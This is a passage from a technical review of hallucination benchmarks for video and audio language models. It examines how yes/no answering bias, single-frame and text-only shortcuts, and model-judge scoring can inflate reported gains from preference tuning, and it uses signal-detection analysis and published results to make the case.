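$$d' = z(B)+z(N),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(N)-z(B)\big]$$

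where $z$ is the same conversion as before. A criterion of zero is neutral, a negative one means that the model leans towards "yes", and a positive one means that it leans towards "no". A change of habit alone moves only $c$.

The same published percentages give these values:

| Version | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, untuned | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 1.32 | −0.38 |
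| with DPO | 1.33 | −0.25 |
| with VDPO | 1.16 | −0.11 |
| with PaMi-VDPO | 1.47 | −0.21 |
| LongVA, untuned | 1.20 | −0.39 |
| with DPO | 1.16 | −0.21 |
| with PaMi-VDPO | 1.37 | −0.14 |

With about 1,000 pairs, chance could produce a difference of roughly 0.17 between two independent values of $d'$. The true figure is probably a little smaller, because the models answer the same questions. DPO did not measurably change the sensitivity of either model, but it moved both criteria towards "no". PaMi-VDPO raised $d'$ by 0.20 on LLaVA-OneVision, just above the 0.17 threshold, and by 0.17 on LongVA, right at it. It also moved the criterion, so its higher scores probably reflect both greater sensitivity and a change in answering habit.

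Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and reference answers barely changed the criterion. The shift towards "no" therefore seems to come from the preference objectives, or from the rejected answers and altered clips they use, and not from the questions.

A pair score still depends on the model's criterion, meaning its threshold for answering "yes". A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on pairs, and so does one that always answers "no". For a fixed sensitivity, the best score comes from a criterion between these extremes, so an untuned model with a strong "yes" habit can raise its score just by moving towards that criterion.

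A rough estimate of the effect of answering habit assumes that tuning changed only the criterion and that the two answers in a pair were independent. On LLaVA-OneVision, the pair score would then have risen by about 1.7 points with DPO's criterion and about 2.1 with PaMi-VDPO's, compared with actual gains of 2.7 and 5.3. On LongVA, it would have risen by about 2.6 points with DPO's criterion and about 3.2 with PaMi-VDPO's, compared with actual gains of 1.3 and 4.1. A change of habit could therefore account for all of DPO's gain on LongVA and much of PaMi-VDPO's, but less than half of PaMi-VDPO's gain on LLaVA-OneVision.

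As before, $d'$ is only a guide, and the answers within a pair are not really independent. The pooled $d'$ could also rise without any improvement within a category. For example, a model might lean towards "yes" on questions about recipes and towards "no" on questions about objects, and tuning might make this leaning more uniform across the five categories. Checking this would require scores for true and false questions in each category.

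### How VideoHallucer measures bias

Wang and colleagues anticipated some of this and report two measures of bias alongside accuracy. One is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", which should be near zero. The other is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", which should be near one half. Video-ChatGPT's figures are 0.40 and 0.89, so it answers "yes" far too often.

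Both measures capture answering habit but not sensitivity. If every answer is "yes" or "no", the first measure equals half the difference between $B$ and $N$. For LLaVA-OneVision, that gives about 12 points before tuning, 8 after DPO, 6 after PaMi-VDPO and 4 after VDPO. VDPO looks best on this measure, although it has the lowest sensitivity of the five versions.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO has a pair score of 32.0%, against 17.8% for Video-LLaVA, and its bias measures are much closer to ideal. Wang and colleagues credit DPO with reducing both bias and hallucination because the two models have similar tuning data.

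The bias measures can be used to check the second part of that claim. They imply that Video-LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the true questions and about 77% of the false ones, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO answered "yes" to 62.5% and about 30%, respectively. The $d'$ values are roughly 0.9 and 0.8. The pair score nearly doubled, but there is no sign that the second model was better at telling true questions from false ones. The models differ in more than DPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it shows how much a pair score can depend on the threshold for answering "yes".

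Some answers are neither "yes" nor "no", and these can distort both the four-pattern breakdown and the bias measures. VideoChat2 is the clearest case. Wang and colleagues describe it as more likely to answer "no", because its share of "yes" answers is 24 points too low. But it got only 25.8% of the false questions right, and a model with a strong "no" habit would be very unlikely to score that low. The bias measures imply that it answered "yes" to about 22% of the false questions, so roughly half of its answers to them were neither "yes" nor "no".

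For such a model, "both wrong" can mean only that it did not answer in the expected format. If that pattern becomes less common after tuning, as it did with PaMi-VDPO on both base models, the cause might be better recognition or only better formatting. The share of answers that are neither "yes" nor "no" would help distinguish the two.

The three human evaluators answered 90% of the true questions and 88.8% of the false ones correctly, and got both questions right in 85% of pairs. They answered yes to both questions in 5.0% of pairs, no to both in 3.8%, and got both wrong in 6.2%. Getting both wrong is the rarest mistake for most models but the most common for people, as one would expect if some of the reference answers were reversed.

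### The answer key of EventHallusion

EventHallusion has no pairs, so the balance between "yes" and "no" as correct answers matters more. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for each group of clips imply 114 yes/no questions about rare events, 102 misleading questions about common events, and 193 about clips that mix the two. Questions in the first two groups name a plausible event that did not happen, so the intended answer is "no". A model that always answered "no" would therefore get those 216 of the 409 questions right and score at least 53%. Two of the eight open models in the later version of the paper, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat2, score below 40%.

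The true figure is probably higher. Questions about the mixed clips come from two templates. The first is about whether anything unexpected happened, and the answer is "yes". The second is about whether someone did a certain thing "throughout the entire video", and the answer should usually be "no" when a rare event interrupts the clip.

How much a change in answering habit can raise the score depends heavily on how many questions use each template. Suppose tuning makes "yes" ten percentage points less likely on every question, whatever the clip shows. If all the mixed questions expect "yes", the total score rises by only 0.6 points, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. If half of them expect "no", it rises by 5.3 points. DPO's gain of 8.6 points on LLaVA-OneVision and PaMi-VDPO's gain of 6.6 are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers are "yes" and how many are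 "no", which anyone can count from the released data.

Scores for each group can also point to a change in answering habit that the total doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues tested a training-free decoding method that contrasts the full video with a version that has fewer frames. With VILA, another open model, the total rose from 63.3% to 66.5%, or by 13 questions. The model got 15 more questions right in the mixed group and one more among the misleading questions, but three fewer among the questions about rare events throughout the clip. Almost all of the improvement was in the mixed group, the only one where "yes" can be right, so a shift towards "yes" may have contributed to it.

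The test scores only the first word of an answer, so it marks a correct answer that begins with "The person" as wrong. The later version of the paper therefore also lists how often each model begins with "yes" or "no". A tuned model could raise its score by learning to begin its answers this way, and that rate would reveal the change.

### Audio models that captioned sounds but answered "yes" too often

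Early audio models had an even stronger habit. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) tested public audio models on AudioCaps clips by having them describe each clip and answer yes/no questions such as "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?" Each of the test's three versions had 15,110 questions about sounds that were present and as many about sounds that were absent. The absent sounds were random in one version, common across the dataset in another, and likely to occur with the sounds in the clip in the third.

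For comparison, Kuan and colleagues built a pipeline from a specialised captioning model, a speech recogniser and ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered the yes/no questions using only the caption and transcript.

The table uses the random absent sounds. Accuracy on the sounds that were present is calculated from the other two accuracy figures, and $d'$ is again calculated from the published percentages. The last column is the share of objects in a model's captions that did not match the labels or reference captions. For the pipeline, these are the captioning model's captions.

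| Model | Right when the sound was present | Right when it was absent | Accuracy | $d'$ | Wrong objects in captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 99.5 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 2.1 | 27.8 |
| SALMONN-13B | 98.6 | 36.6 | 67.6 | 1.9 | 43.8 |
| SALMONN-7B | 98.6 | 13.4 | 56.0 | 1.1 | 33.1 |
| LTU-AS | 59.5 | 43.9 | 51.7 | 0.1 | 91.9 |
| Captioning pipeline | 62.0 | 97.6 | 79.8 | 2.3 | 27.4 |

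Qwen-Audio-Chat's captions mentioned about as many wrong objects, and about as many real ones, as the specialised captioner's did. But the model was almost 15 points less accurate than the pipeline on the yes/no questions. Kuan and colleagues conclude that such models can process the sounds but struggle to understand this type of question.

The values of $d'$ suggest a simpler explanation for Qwen-Audio-Chat's results. Its sensitivity is not far below the pipeline's, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from the threshold. Qwen-Audio-Chat answered "yes" to 84% of the questions, and the pipeline to only 32%. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, Qwen-Audio-Chat would answer around 85% correctly. This estimate is rough because $d'$ is unstable when one accuracy is close to 100%, but even a $d'$ of 1.8 would give more than 80% accuracy. LTU-AS, by contrast, hardly distinguished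 present sounds from absent ones, and its captions were also poor.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Kuan and colleagues used five versions, and Qwen-Audio-Chat's F1 score had a standard deviation of 23 points across them. F1 here refers to correct "no" answers, so a model that rarely answers "no" gets a low score. Adding "Focus on the given audio and answer the following question" raised SALMONN-7B's F1 score by 32 points and lowered LTU-AS's by 12. Adding a sentence to the prompt can thus raise this kind of score as much as many tuning methods do.

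These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer one has the same habit. In the results of *OmniDPO*, untuned Qwen2.5-Omni had almost the same profile on AVHBench's sound questions as SALMONN-13B has here. A change of habit may well also explain much of the 27-point gain that Cosgrove and colleagues got with Qwen2-Audio on questions about whether a sound occurs. A model like Qwen-Audio-Chat could gain about 20 points from a better threshold alone, though their gain is larger and their model and clips differ. Measuring accuracy separately for present and absent sounds would show how much of the gain came from a change of habit.

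### The same clips as multiple choice

A multiple-choice question largely removes the effect of the threshold, because the model only has to pick the best option. If the model tends to accept every description, that tendency favors all the options equally. Comparing the two formats on the same clips can therefore show how much of a low yes/no score comes from answering habit.

*VIDHALLUC* allows this comparison for its questions about actions. The yes/no version names either the real action or a similar one, while the multiple-choice version offers both, along with two irrelevant actions. Li and colleagues found that six of the ten models they tested scored at least 20 points higher on multiple choice. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 26.6% on yes/no questions and 77.6% on multiple choice. They attribute the gap to the lack of alternatives in the yes/no version, where a model has to reject a similar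 action without having the correct one as an option.

Some of the gap probably comes from scoring. The very low scores suggest that a yes/no item counts only when the model is right about both clips, which would lower even an unbiased model's score. Squaring the multiple-choice score is a simple way to allow for this, since it gives the share of pairs a model would get right if its errors were independent.

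| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 26.6 | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| PLLaVA | 35.3 | 77.0 | 59.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 70.3 |
| VILA1.5 | 58.5 | 81.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 91.0 | 82.7 |

For GPT-4o, the squared score is close to the actual one, so stricter scoring is enough to explain its gap. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, stricter scoring explains about 17 of the 51 points. Most of the remaining 34 probably come from its tendency to answer yes when an action is plausible, although the irrelevant options may also make the multiple-choice version easier. People scored slightly higher on the yes/no questions (95.1%) than on the multiple-choice version (93.3%).

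Running both yes/no and multiple-choice questions before and after tuning would be an easy check. If the yes/no score rises and the multiple-choice score on the same clips does not, a change in answering habit is the likely reason. Li and colleagues' method involves no training and gives more weight to salient parts of the picture. It raised Video-LLaVA's yes/no score by 7.0 points and its multiple-choice score by 1.8. It raised VILA1.5's yes/no score by 2.2 points but did not raise its multiple-choice score. With Video-ChatGPT, both scores rose by more than four points, which is better evidence that the model recognised more actions.

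### What pairing achieves and what it misses

Paired yes/no questions are still a reasonable design. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no questions because scores for free descriptions depend on the prompt and the length of the text, and because the alternatives require elaborate rules or a language model that may itself hallucinate. They paired the questions so that a model could not raise its score by doing better on the false ones at the expense of the true ones. The pairing works to a considerable extent, since VDPO's accuracy on false questions rose by 7.1 points but its pair score rose by only 2.6.

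Pairing also exposes a tendency to answer both questions the same way, which a single-question test can't detect. *ELV-Halluc* (2026) points out that most models have this tendency and that it pushes their pair scores below what random answers would get. Ding and colleagues' figures show it too. Given its accuracies, the untuned LLaVA-OneVision would get 51.1% of pairs fully right if it answered the two questions in a pair independently, but it got 48.5%.

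Like VidHal's ranking task, yes/no pairs only test how a model judges claims that somebody else wrote. *ARGUS* (2025), a benchmark for free video captions, argues that judging claims is easier than writing a description, and that a description can also fail by leaving things out. Wang and colleagues report a positive correlation across models between their scores and caption-based measures. That doesn't guarantee that tuning one model will change both measures together, particularly if tuning mainly shifts the model's threshold for answering "yes", which it doesn't use when writing a free description.

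Pairs also fail to detect habits that depend on what a question is about. In the how-to part of VideoHallucer, the false questions mostly name a final step that is missing from the video. In the examples that Wang and colleagues released, the right answer is "yes" to melting butter for pancakes and "no" to pouring maple syrup on top, and "yes" to blending the ingredients for hummus and "no" to topping it with olive oil and paprika. A model that learned to accept preparation steps and reject serving steps would get both answers in each pair right without using the video. Its pair score and its $d'$ would both rise, since they depend only on whether the model separates true questions from false ones, not on how it does so.

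## Tests with the video removed, cut to one frame or reordered

A model can answer some of VideoHallucer's how-to questions without the video, for example by drawing on general knowledge of how people make hummus. Researchers can measure how much a score depends on this kind of knowledge by rerunning the test with the video removed. If the score stays about the same, the model can do the test without the video, and a gain on it is weak evidence of better grounding.

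### What each kind of input leaves in place

Researchers can also remove only part of the evidence:

- The question alone, or the question with blank frames, leaves only the wording and the model's general knowledge.
- One frame adds the people, objects and setting at a single moment.
- Shuffled frames show everything the model would normally get, but in random order.
- Reversed frames keep neighbouring moments together but run time backwards.

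*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines the multiframe gain as accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on one frame, and the order gain as accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on shuffled frames. The paper also varies the timestamps separately from the frames, which matters for models that receive a written time before each frame. If the timestamps move with their frames, the model could work out the original order, and shuffling would remove less information about order than it seems to.

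A high score without the video evidence shows that a model can answer the questions without it, but not that the model ignores the video when it has one. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may refuse to answer when it receives no video, or the unusual input may disrupt its answers.

### VideoHallucer without the video

In *ARGUS*, GPT-4o answered a random subset of the VideoHallucer hallucination suite from the text of the questions alone. It got both answers right in 32.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers, and in 61.3% of pairs on how-to questions that contain false information. With the video, GPT-4o scored 53.3% on the whole suite in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, so the video clearly helps overall.

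Most of GPT-4o's above-chance accuracy without the video may come from those how-to questions. They make up about 15% of the full suite, and if the random subset had the same mix, GPT-4o would have averaged only about 27% on the other questions. Its accuracy could still be well above chance in some of the other categories and well below it in others.

The 25% figure also holds only if the model says "yes" half the time. If a blind model says "yes" at random with probability $p$, it gets $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right, which is 25% for $p=0.5$ but only 9% for $p=0.9$. Tuning that only made a model say "yes" less often could raise its blind pair score by many points.

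*ARGUS* ran this experiment only on VideoHallucer. VIDHALLUC's paired yes/no questions about actions hardly need a run without the video, because their wording alone can't give the answer. The wording might give away the answer in EventHallusion and in VIDHALLUC's order questions, so the test matters more there.

### Single-frame bias

*Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2022), which predates today's video language models, describes a model trained on a single random frame from each video. On DiDeMo, where a model must find the video that matches a paragraph, this model ranked the correct video first in 47.4% of searches, compared with 42.8% for CLIP4Clip, which trained on 64 frames per video. It also did slightly better than most of its rivals at answering questions about videos. Lei and colleagues concluded that popular datasets had a "static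 appearance bias", meaning they mostly rewarded recognising objects and scenes.

The result shows that a model could do well on these datasets without ever learning from differences between frames. One frame may still not be enough to answer, since the model received 12 or 32 frames at test time on the retrieval tasks.

Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Time*, removed frames at test time instead. They examined NExT-QA and MVBench, a suite of 20 tasks meant to require reasoning about time, and then built TVBench to close the shortcuts they found. All three are general multiple-choice tests, not hallucination suites. These are the accuracies of Tarsier-34B, an open video model:

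| Input | NExT-QA | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 20.0 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Question only | 47.6 | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 71.3 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 78.5 | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed frames | 77.6 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Full video | 79.0 | 67.6 | 55.5 |

Reordering the frames lowered the NExT-QA score by only half a point, so a model could lose much of its ability to use frame order and still get the same score. In the general tests of Ding and colleagues, plain VDPO left the NExT-QA score unchanged. That result is therefore weak evidence that tuning preserved the ability.

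Models can answer some MVBench questions without the video because of how its designers wrote them. ChatGPT helped generate the questions for 11 of the 20 tasks, and some of the wrong options are absurd, such as removing something "into" something. In the counting task, the right answer is 3 for 90 of the 200 questions. Without any video, GPT-4o answered 3 for 88 of those 90 and got 44.0% of the task right, about the same as with the video. TVBench uses fixed templates, balanced answers in many tasks, and wrong options that a model can rule out only by attending to time. In questions about order, for example, both options are actions that occur in the clip.

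Reversed clips give the clearest sign that a model tracks the order of events. On TVBench's questions about opposite actions, where random guessing scores 50%, Tarsier-34B scored 84.4% on normal clips and 19.1% on reversed ones. A model confused by strange footage should drop to about 50%. A score far below that means the model's answers changed with the direction of the action, as they should.

*TimeBlind* (2026) reports a test on which these shortcuts fail even for a much newer model. GPT-5's accuracy on individual questions was close to chance when it was given a single frame, the question alone or shuffled frames.

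### How many questions need the video

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted the questions of seven general video tests by the evidence they require. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judges of what a model can answer:

- If both models were right without the video, the question counts as answerable from text.
- If both were right with the original frames and again after two random shuffles, it counts as "semantic".
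- If at least one was right with the original frames but wrong after shuffling, it counts as "temporal".
- Everything else goes into a leftover group, which includes questions too hard for either model.

| Test | Text | Semantic | Temporal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Video-MME | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| MLVU | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
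| LongVideoBench | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| PerceptionTest | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

Chance has some effect on these shares. Two models guessing independently among four options would both be right about 6% of the time, so LVBench's 9.0% is not much above chance, while NExT-QA's 34.8% is far above it. The temporal share may be too high, because a model can guess right on the original video and wrong after shuffling. Among questions where both models only guess from four options, and guess again independently after shuffling, about a third would be labeled "temporal".

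Feng and colleagues did not test single frames, so the "semantic" group includes questions that require several frames in any order. They also report results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the base model in Ding and colleagues' main comparison. It scored 59.0% on Video-MME, and the shares above imply that about 40% of its correct answers were on questions that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer from the text alone. Fewer than 9% were on temporal questions. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of its accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

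The criticism is now common enough that people audit benchmarks in bulk. *Video-Index* (2026) applies shortcut tests to 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, it uses these tests to select questions that depend on vision and on frame order.

### When a static cue is good evidence

One question in Feng and colleagues' paper asks what speed the dashboard displays in a video. A model that reads the speed from a single clear frame has used the video properly. The same is true of many hallucination questions. In EventHallusion's clip of people standing in the traffic lane, one frame can show that the car is on the crossing. Each frame of a real scene carries a lot of information, so a high one-frame score isn't a defect in a test of objects or scenery. Feng and colleagues accept this, since the shorter test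 they recommend keeps the semantic questions and drops only the text-answerable and leftover ones.

A single frame can lead a model to guess about something the frame doesn't show. For example, a model shown a child sitting at the top of a slide may report that the child slides down. A test exposes this as a guess only if the child does something else in the video, such as climbing back down the ladder.

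Whether a high single-frame score is a problem therefore depends on what the test is supposed to measure. One frame is enough to show that a dog is present, but usually not which of two events came first. If a model scores high on a test of event order with only one frame, the test is measuring something else.

### Videos that contradict the expected answer

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, point out that the shortcut and the video usually give the same answer in natural footage. They built REVEAL to make the two disagree. It has five groups of tests and covers twelve models, though not every model took every test:

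- Camera motion. The scene stays fixed while the camera pans, tilts or zooms, and the model picks one of six movements. Another test asks whether a car changes lanes.
- Split frames. Each frame shows about 19% of the picture, and the rest appears in the frames around it.
- False claims. A user who claims to be a video expert makes a false statement about the clip and asks whether it is true.
- Language shortcuts. The model answers questions about the order of cooking steps after the researchers rearrange the steps, replace the clip with black frames or substitute an unrelated video.
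- Broken expectations. The researchers reverse clips, cut out an action, or add oddities such as inserted objects and shuffled frames.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The human scores come from smaller samples.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | 24.3 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 98 |
| Rejecting a false claim | 78.9 | 48.1 | 29.9 | 89.6 |
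| Rearranged cooking steps | 69.1 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 94.9 |
| Black frames | 9.3 | 56.8 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Unrelated video | 72.4 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 96.1 |
| Oddities in the picture | 91.3 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 93.0 |
| Oddities in time | 30.6 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 97.0 |
| Missing action, multiple choice | 70.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 82.0 |

With black frames, the right answer is that the video doesn't show the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually fabricated an action or an order instead. It wasn't ignoring video in general, though, because it followed the rearranged steps fairly well when the video contained them. GPT-5-nano usually answered correctly on black frames but followed rearranged steps poorly. Tuning could therefore teach a model to say that a blank video doesn't show the action without improving its use of real videos.

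For the six models tested on the cooking clips, between 56% and 70% of errors matched the answer that the normal recipe would suggest, compared with 2.6% for people. This is strong evidence that the language prior causes many of the models' mistakes on these clips, although the clips are designed so that relying on it leads to errors.

The split frames test whether models combine information across time or mostly read frames one by one. On questions about time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% to 8% and GPT-5-nano from 57% to 19%, while people kept 97% of their correct answers. The strange appearance of the clips could explain part of the drop. In a separate control, Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, so spreading the same evidence over time caused much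 of the difficulty.

Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe on the vision encoder's output could tell forward from reversed clips 73.1% of the time, but probes on the late layers of the language model managed only 51% to 53%, about the same as guessing. For camera motion, probe accuracy was already low at the encoder's output, at 39.3% against a chance level of 25%, and was no better in later layers.

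If the encoder captures the direction of time but the language model loses it, preference tuning the language model might recover it. Tuning the language model alone can't restore information that the encoder never passed on, although it can change how the model guesses. The probes detect only what a simple classifier can find, and they cover one model, so this account is plausible but may not hold generally.

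REVEAL also has gaps, which Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five groups have no question-only run, and the tests of time and of split frames have no single-frame run. The false-claim test has no matching true claims, so it can't distinguish a model that agrees with everyone from one that defers to a false expert.

### INFACT and the reward for never changing an answer

*INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is a hallucination suite designed to include tests with the video removed or damaged. Some of its 9,800 questions are about what a video shows, and others also require world knowledge. Many of the first kind come from MVBench and Video-MME, but Yang and colleagues used several language models to filter out questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

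The filter seems to have worked. Across 14 models, accuracy on questions about what the video shows ranged from 26.1% to 30.5% with the question alone and from 43.4% to 78.4% with the video. PLLaVA-13B and Gemini 3 Flash were one point apart without the video and almost 33 points apart with it, so better guessing from the text can't explain the larger gap.

Yang and colleagues then changed the videos and measured what happened to answers that had been correct. The resist rate is the share of those answers that stay correct after changes that shouldn't matter, such as blur, noise, compression, misleading captions or faulty subtitles. The temporal sensitivity score is the share that change after the researchers shuffle or reverse a video whose order does matter. These are some results for questions about what the video shows:

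| Model | Question only | Full video | Resist rate, degraded picture | Resist rate, misleading input | Temporal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-13B | 28.5 | 45.8 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.8 | 53.1 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.5 | 68.7 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5 | 78.4 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 |

PLLaVA-13B still correctly answered almost all the order questions it had previously gotten right after the order information was removed from the videos. It must have based those answers on something else, such as the objects in the frames or the wording of the questions.

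Several models did even worse on the questions that require world knowledge, where eight of the twelve open models had a temporal sensitivity of exactly zero. The order questions there ask whether the steps of a procedure are correct. A model that always answers "correct" would score zero, so that habit explains the result as well as an inability to perceive time does. Yang and colleagues had also already put the steps in some of the source clips in the wrong order. If those clips are in the order-sensitive set, "incorrect" is still the right answer after more shuffling, but the score penalises a model for keeping it.

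As a check, Yang and colleagues compared questions that depend on order with ones that don't. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shuffling or reversing the video changed 20.5% of the correct answers to order-dependent questions and 4.5% of those to the others, so confusion from the altered footage explains only a small part of the effect. The exact values are uncertain because Tarsier-34B has an overall sensitivity of 21.5% in this check, but 18.3% and zero for the two kinds of question in the main results.

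A more serious problem is that INFACT's average reliability score gives equal weight to the two resist rates and the temporal sensitivity score. A model that ignored the video and always repeated its answer would score 100% on both resist rates and zero on temporal sensitivity, for an average of 66.7%. Every open model in the study averaged less than that on both kinds of question. A tuned model could raise its average just by changing its answers less often, so the temporal sensitivity score needs to be reported separately.

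### What a gain after tuning could contain

Running the same removals before and after tuning would show which part of a gain needs the video. If $B$ is accuracy with the question alone, $S$ with one frame and $F$ with the full video, then

$$\Delta F=\Delta B+\Delta(S-B)+\Delta(F-S)$$

where $\Delta$ is the tuned model's value minus the base model's. Suppose the base model scores 33%, 42% and 48% on the three inputs, and the tuned model scores 37%, 47% and 53%. The full-video gain is five points. Of these, four appear without any video, one comes with the first frame, and the remaining frames add nothing new.

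A rise in $B$, the score with the video removed, could come from a stronger language prior, a better answer format or a change in answering habit. A rise in $S-B$, where $S$ is the score with one frame, suggests that the model reads static pictures better. That is real grounding for questions about objects, but it may be a shortcut for questions about events. Only a rise in $F-S$, where $F$ is the score with the full video, requires more than one frame, though it could still come from spotting an object that the single frame missed. Shuffling the frames would show how much of that rise depends on their order.

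The sum is exact for the totals, but it doesn't show what caused each answer. A model can do worse with the video than without it. On MVBench's questions about opposite actions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.5% from text alone and 64.5% with the video. Recording which questions each model gets right under each input would be more informative than subtracting percentages.

Shuffled frames are also a poor test for some tuned models. A model trained with VDPO or PaMi-VDPO may have learned to reject its usual answer when the frames look scrambled. Its score on shuffled clips would then fall, and the order gain would rise, even if the model understood order no better than before. Question-only and single-frame runs avoid this problem. Reversed clips of actions with natural opposites also avoid it, if the test scores the model on naming the new action and not just on no longer naming the old one.

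There seems to be no published evidence of this kind for preference-tuned video models. In their main results, Ding and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues compare base and tuned models with the video present, but neither set of results includes blind or single-frame scores for both models. In their image experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the pictures during training, which doesn't show what the tuned model could do without pictures at test time.

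The gap affects how authors interpret their gains. *LeanPO* (2025), which covers another form of preference tuning, reports significant improvements on Video-MME, which it describes as focusing more on temporal reasoning, but no obvious improvement on MLVU and LongVideoBench. In Feng and colleagues' breakdown, Video-MME has a smaller share of temporal questions than either of those tests and a larger share that models can answer from text. *LeanPO* attributes the weaker results on the other two to the limited number of frames, which may be right. Scores without the video, before and after tuning, would help to test that explanation.

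*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports the accuracy of versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B tuned with reinforcement learning, both on full benchmarks and on the questions that require the video. This is closer to the comparison needed for preference tuning, though reinforcement learning is a different method from DPO. Researchers who still have their base and DPO-tuned models could make the same comparison without further training.

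## Free-form answers scored by a model judge

Yes/no probes can miss details that a model invents when it writes freely. *ARGUS* reports that LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, then described two in its caption. To catch errors like this, researchers have to let the model write open-ended answers and then score the text.

Comparing a free-form answer with a reference word by word works badly, because "he tumbles into the lake" and "a man falls in the water" can describe the same event but share almost no words. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark on events in long videos, describes exact string matching as too brittle for this reason. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a model judge. For short answers, the judge usually gets the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a true/false verdict and a quality score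 from 0 to 5. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) used this procedure on four question-answering datasets. For longer descriptions, it had the judge rate five qualities, including correctness, detail and understanding of time.

The judge usually doesn't see the video. It measures agreement with the reference text, so it can't check anything the reference leaves out.

### A judge that also produced the training data

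The best-known early use of DPO on a video model relied on a judge twice, once to make the preference pairs and once to evaluate the result. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, built a model called LLaVA-Hound-DPO in these steps:

- GPT-4V wrote detailed captions for 900,000 videos from WebVid, VIDAL and ActivityNet, based on ten frames from each.
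- ChatGPT turned 80,000 of the captions into 240,000 questions with reference answers.
- The researchers trained a model based on Video-LLaVA on the captions, and then on these questions together with questions about images.
- For 20,000 of the questions, the fine-tuned model wrote six answers each, with enough randomness that the answers differed.
- ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5, using the caption and the reference answer as evidence. It had to explain its judgment before giving the score.
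- For each question, the researchers picked one answer at random from those scoring 3 or more and one from those scoring below 3. Questions whose answers all fell on one side dropped out, which left about 17,000 pairs for DPO.

The scoring uses the caption in place of the video throughout. This kept the total scoring cost under $20, whereas an earlier project paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences. But an answer that repeats something GPT-4V invented in the caption looks correct, and a true detail missing from the caption can look like a hallucination.

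ChatGPT also had to give one score for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness combined, so the score measured more than hallucination. An answer could lose to another because it was incomplete or badly written, even if everything in it was true.

To test the judge, Zhang, Gui and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-4V, which was given the video frames instead of the caption. They used 490 videos with two answers each, one ChatGPT had preferred and one it had not. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47. Excluding ties, the two judges agreed on the better answer in slightly over 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. If GPT-4V was right whenever they disagreed, the judge scored the worse answer higher in nearly 30% of the untied pairs.

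More than three quarters of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's, which means they differed by at most one point, since scores are whole numbers. But one point can turn a 2 into a 3 and a rejected answer into a preferred one. GPT-4V also gave higher scores on average, 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. And because GPT-4V had also written the captions, any mistake it made in both captioning and scoring would count as agreement.

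### When the trainer and the examiner use the same rubric

Zhang, Gui and colleagues evaluated the model on three older datasets with single-word reference answers (MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA). They also wrote new questions about videos from the same datasets, again using detailed captions. The table gives average accuracy over the three datasets.

| Questions | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-Hound before DPO | LLaVA-Hound after DPO |
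|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions, one-word references | 59.70 | 62.65 | 70.75 |
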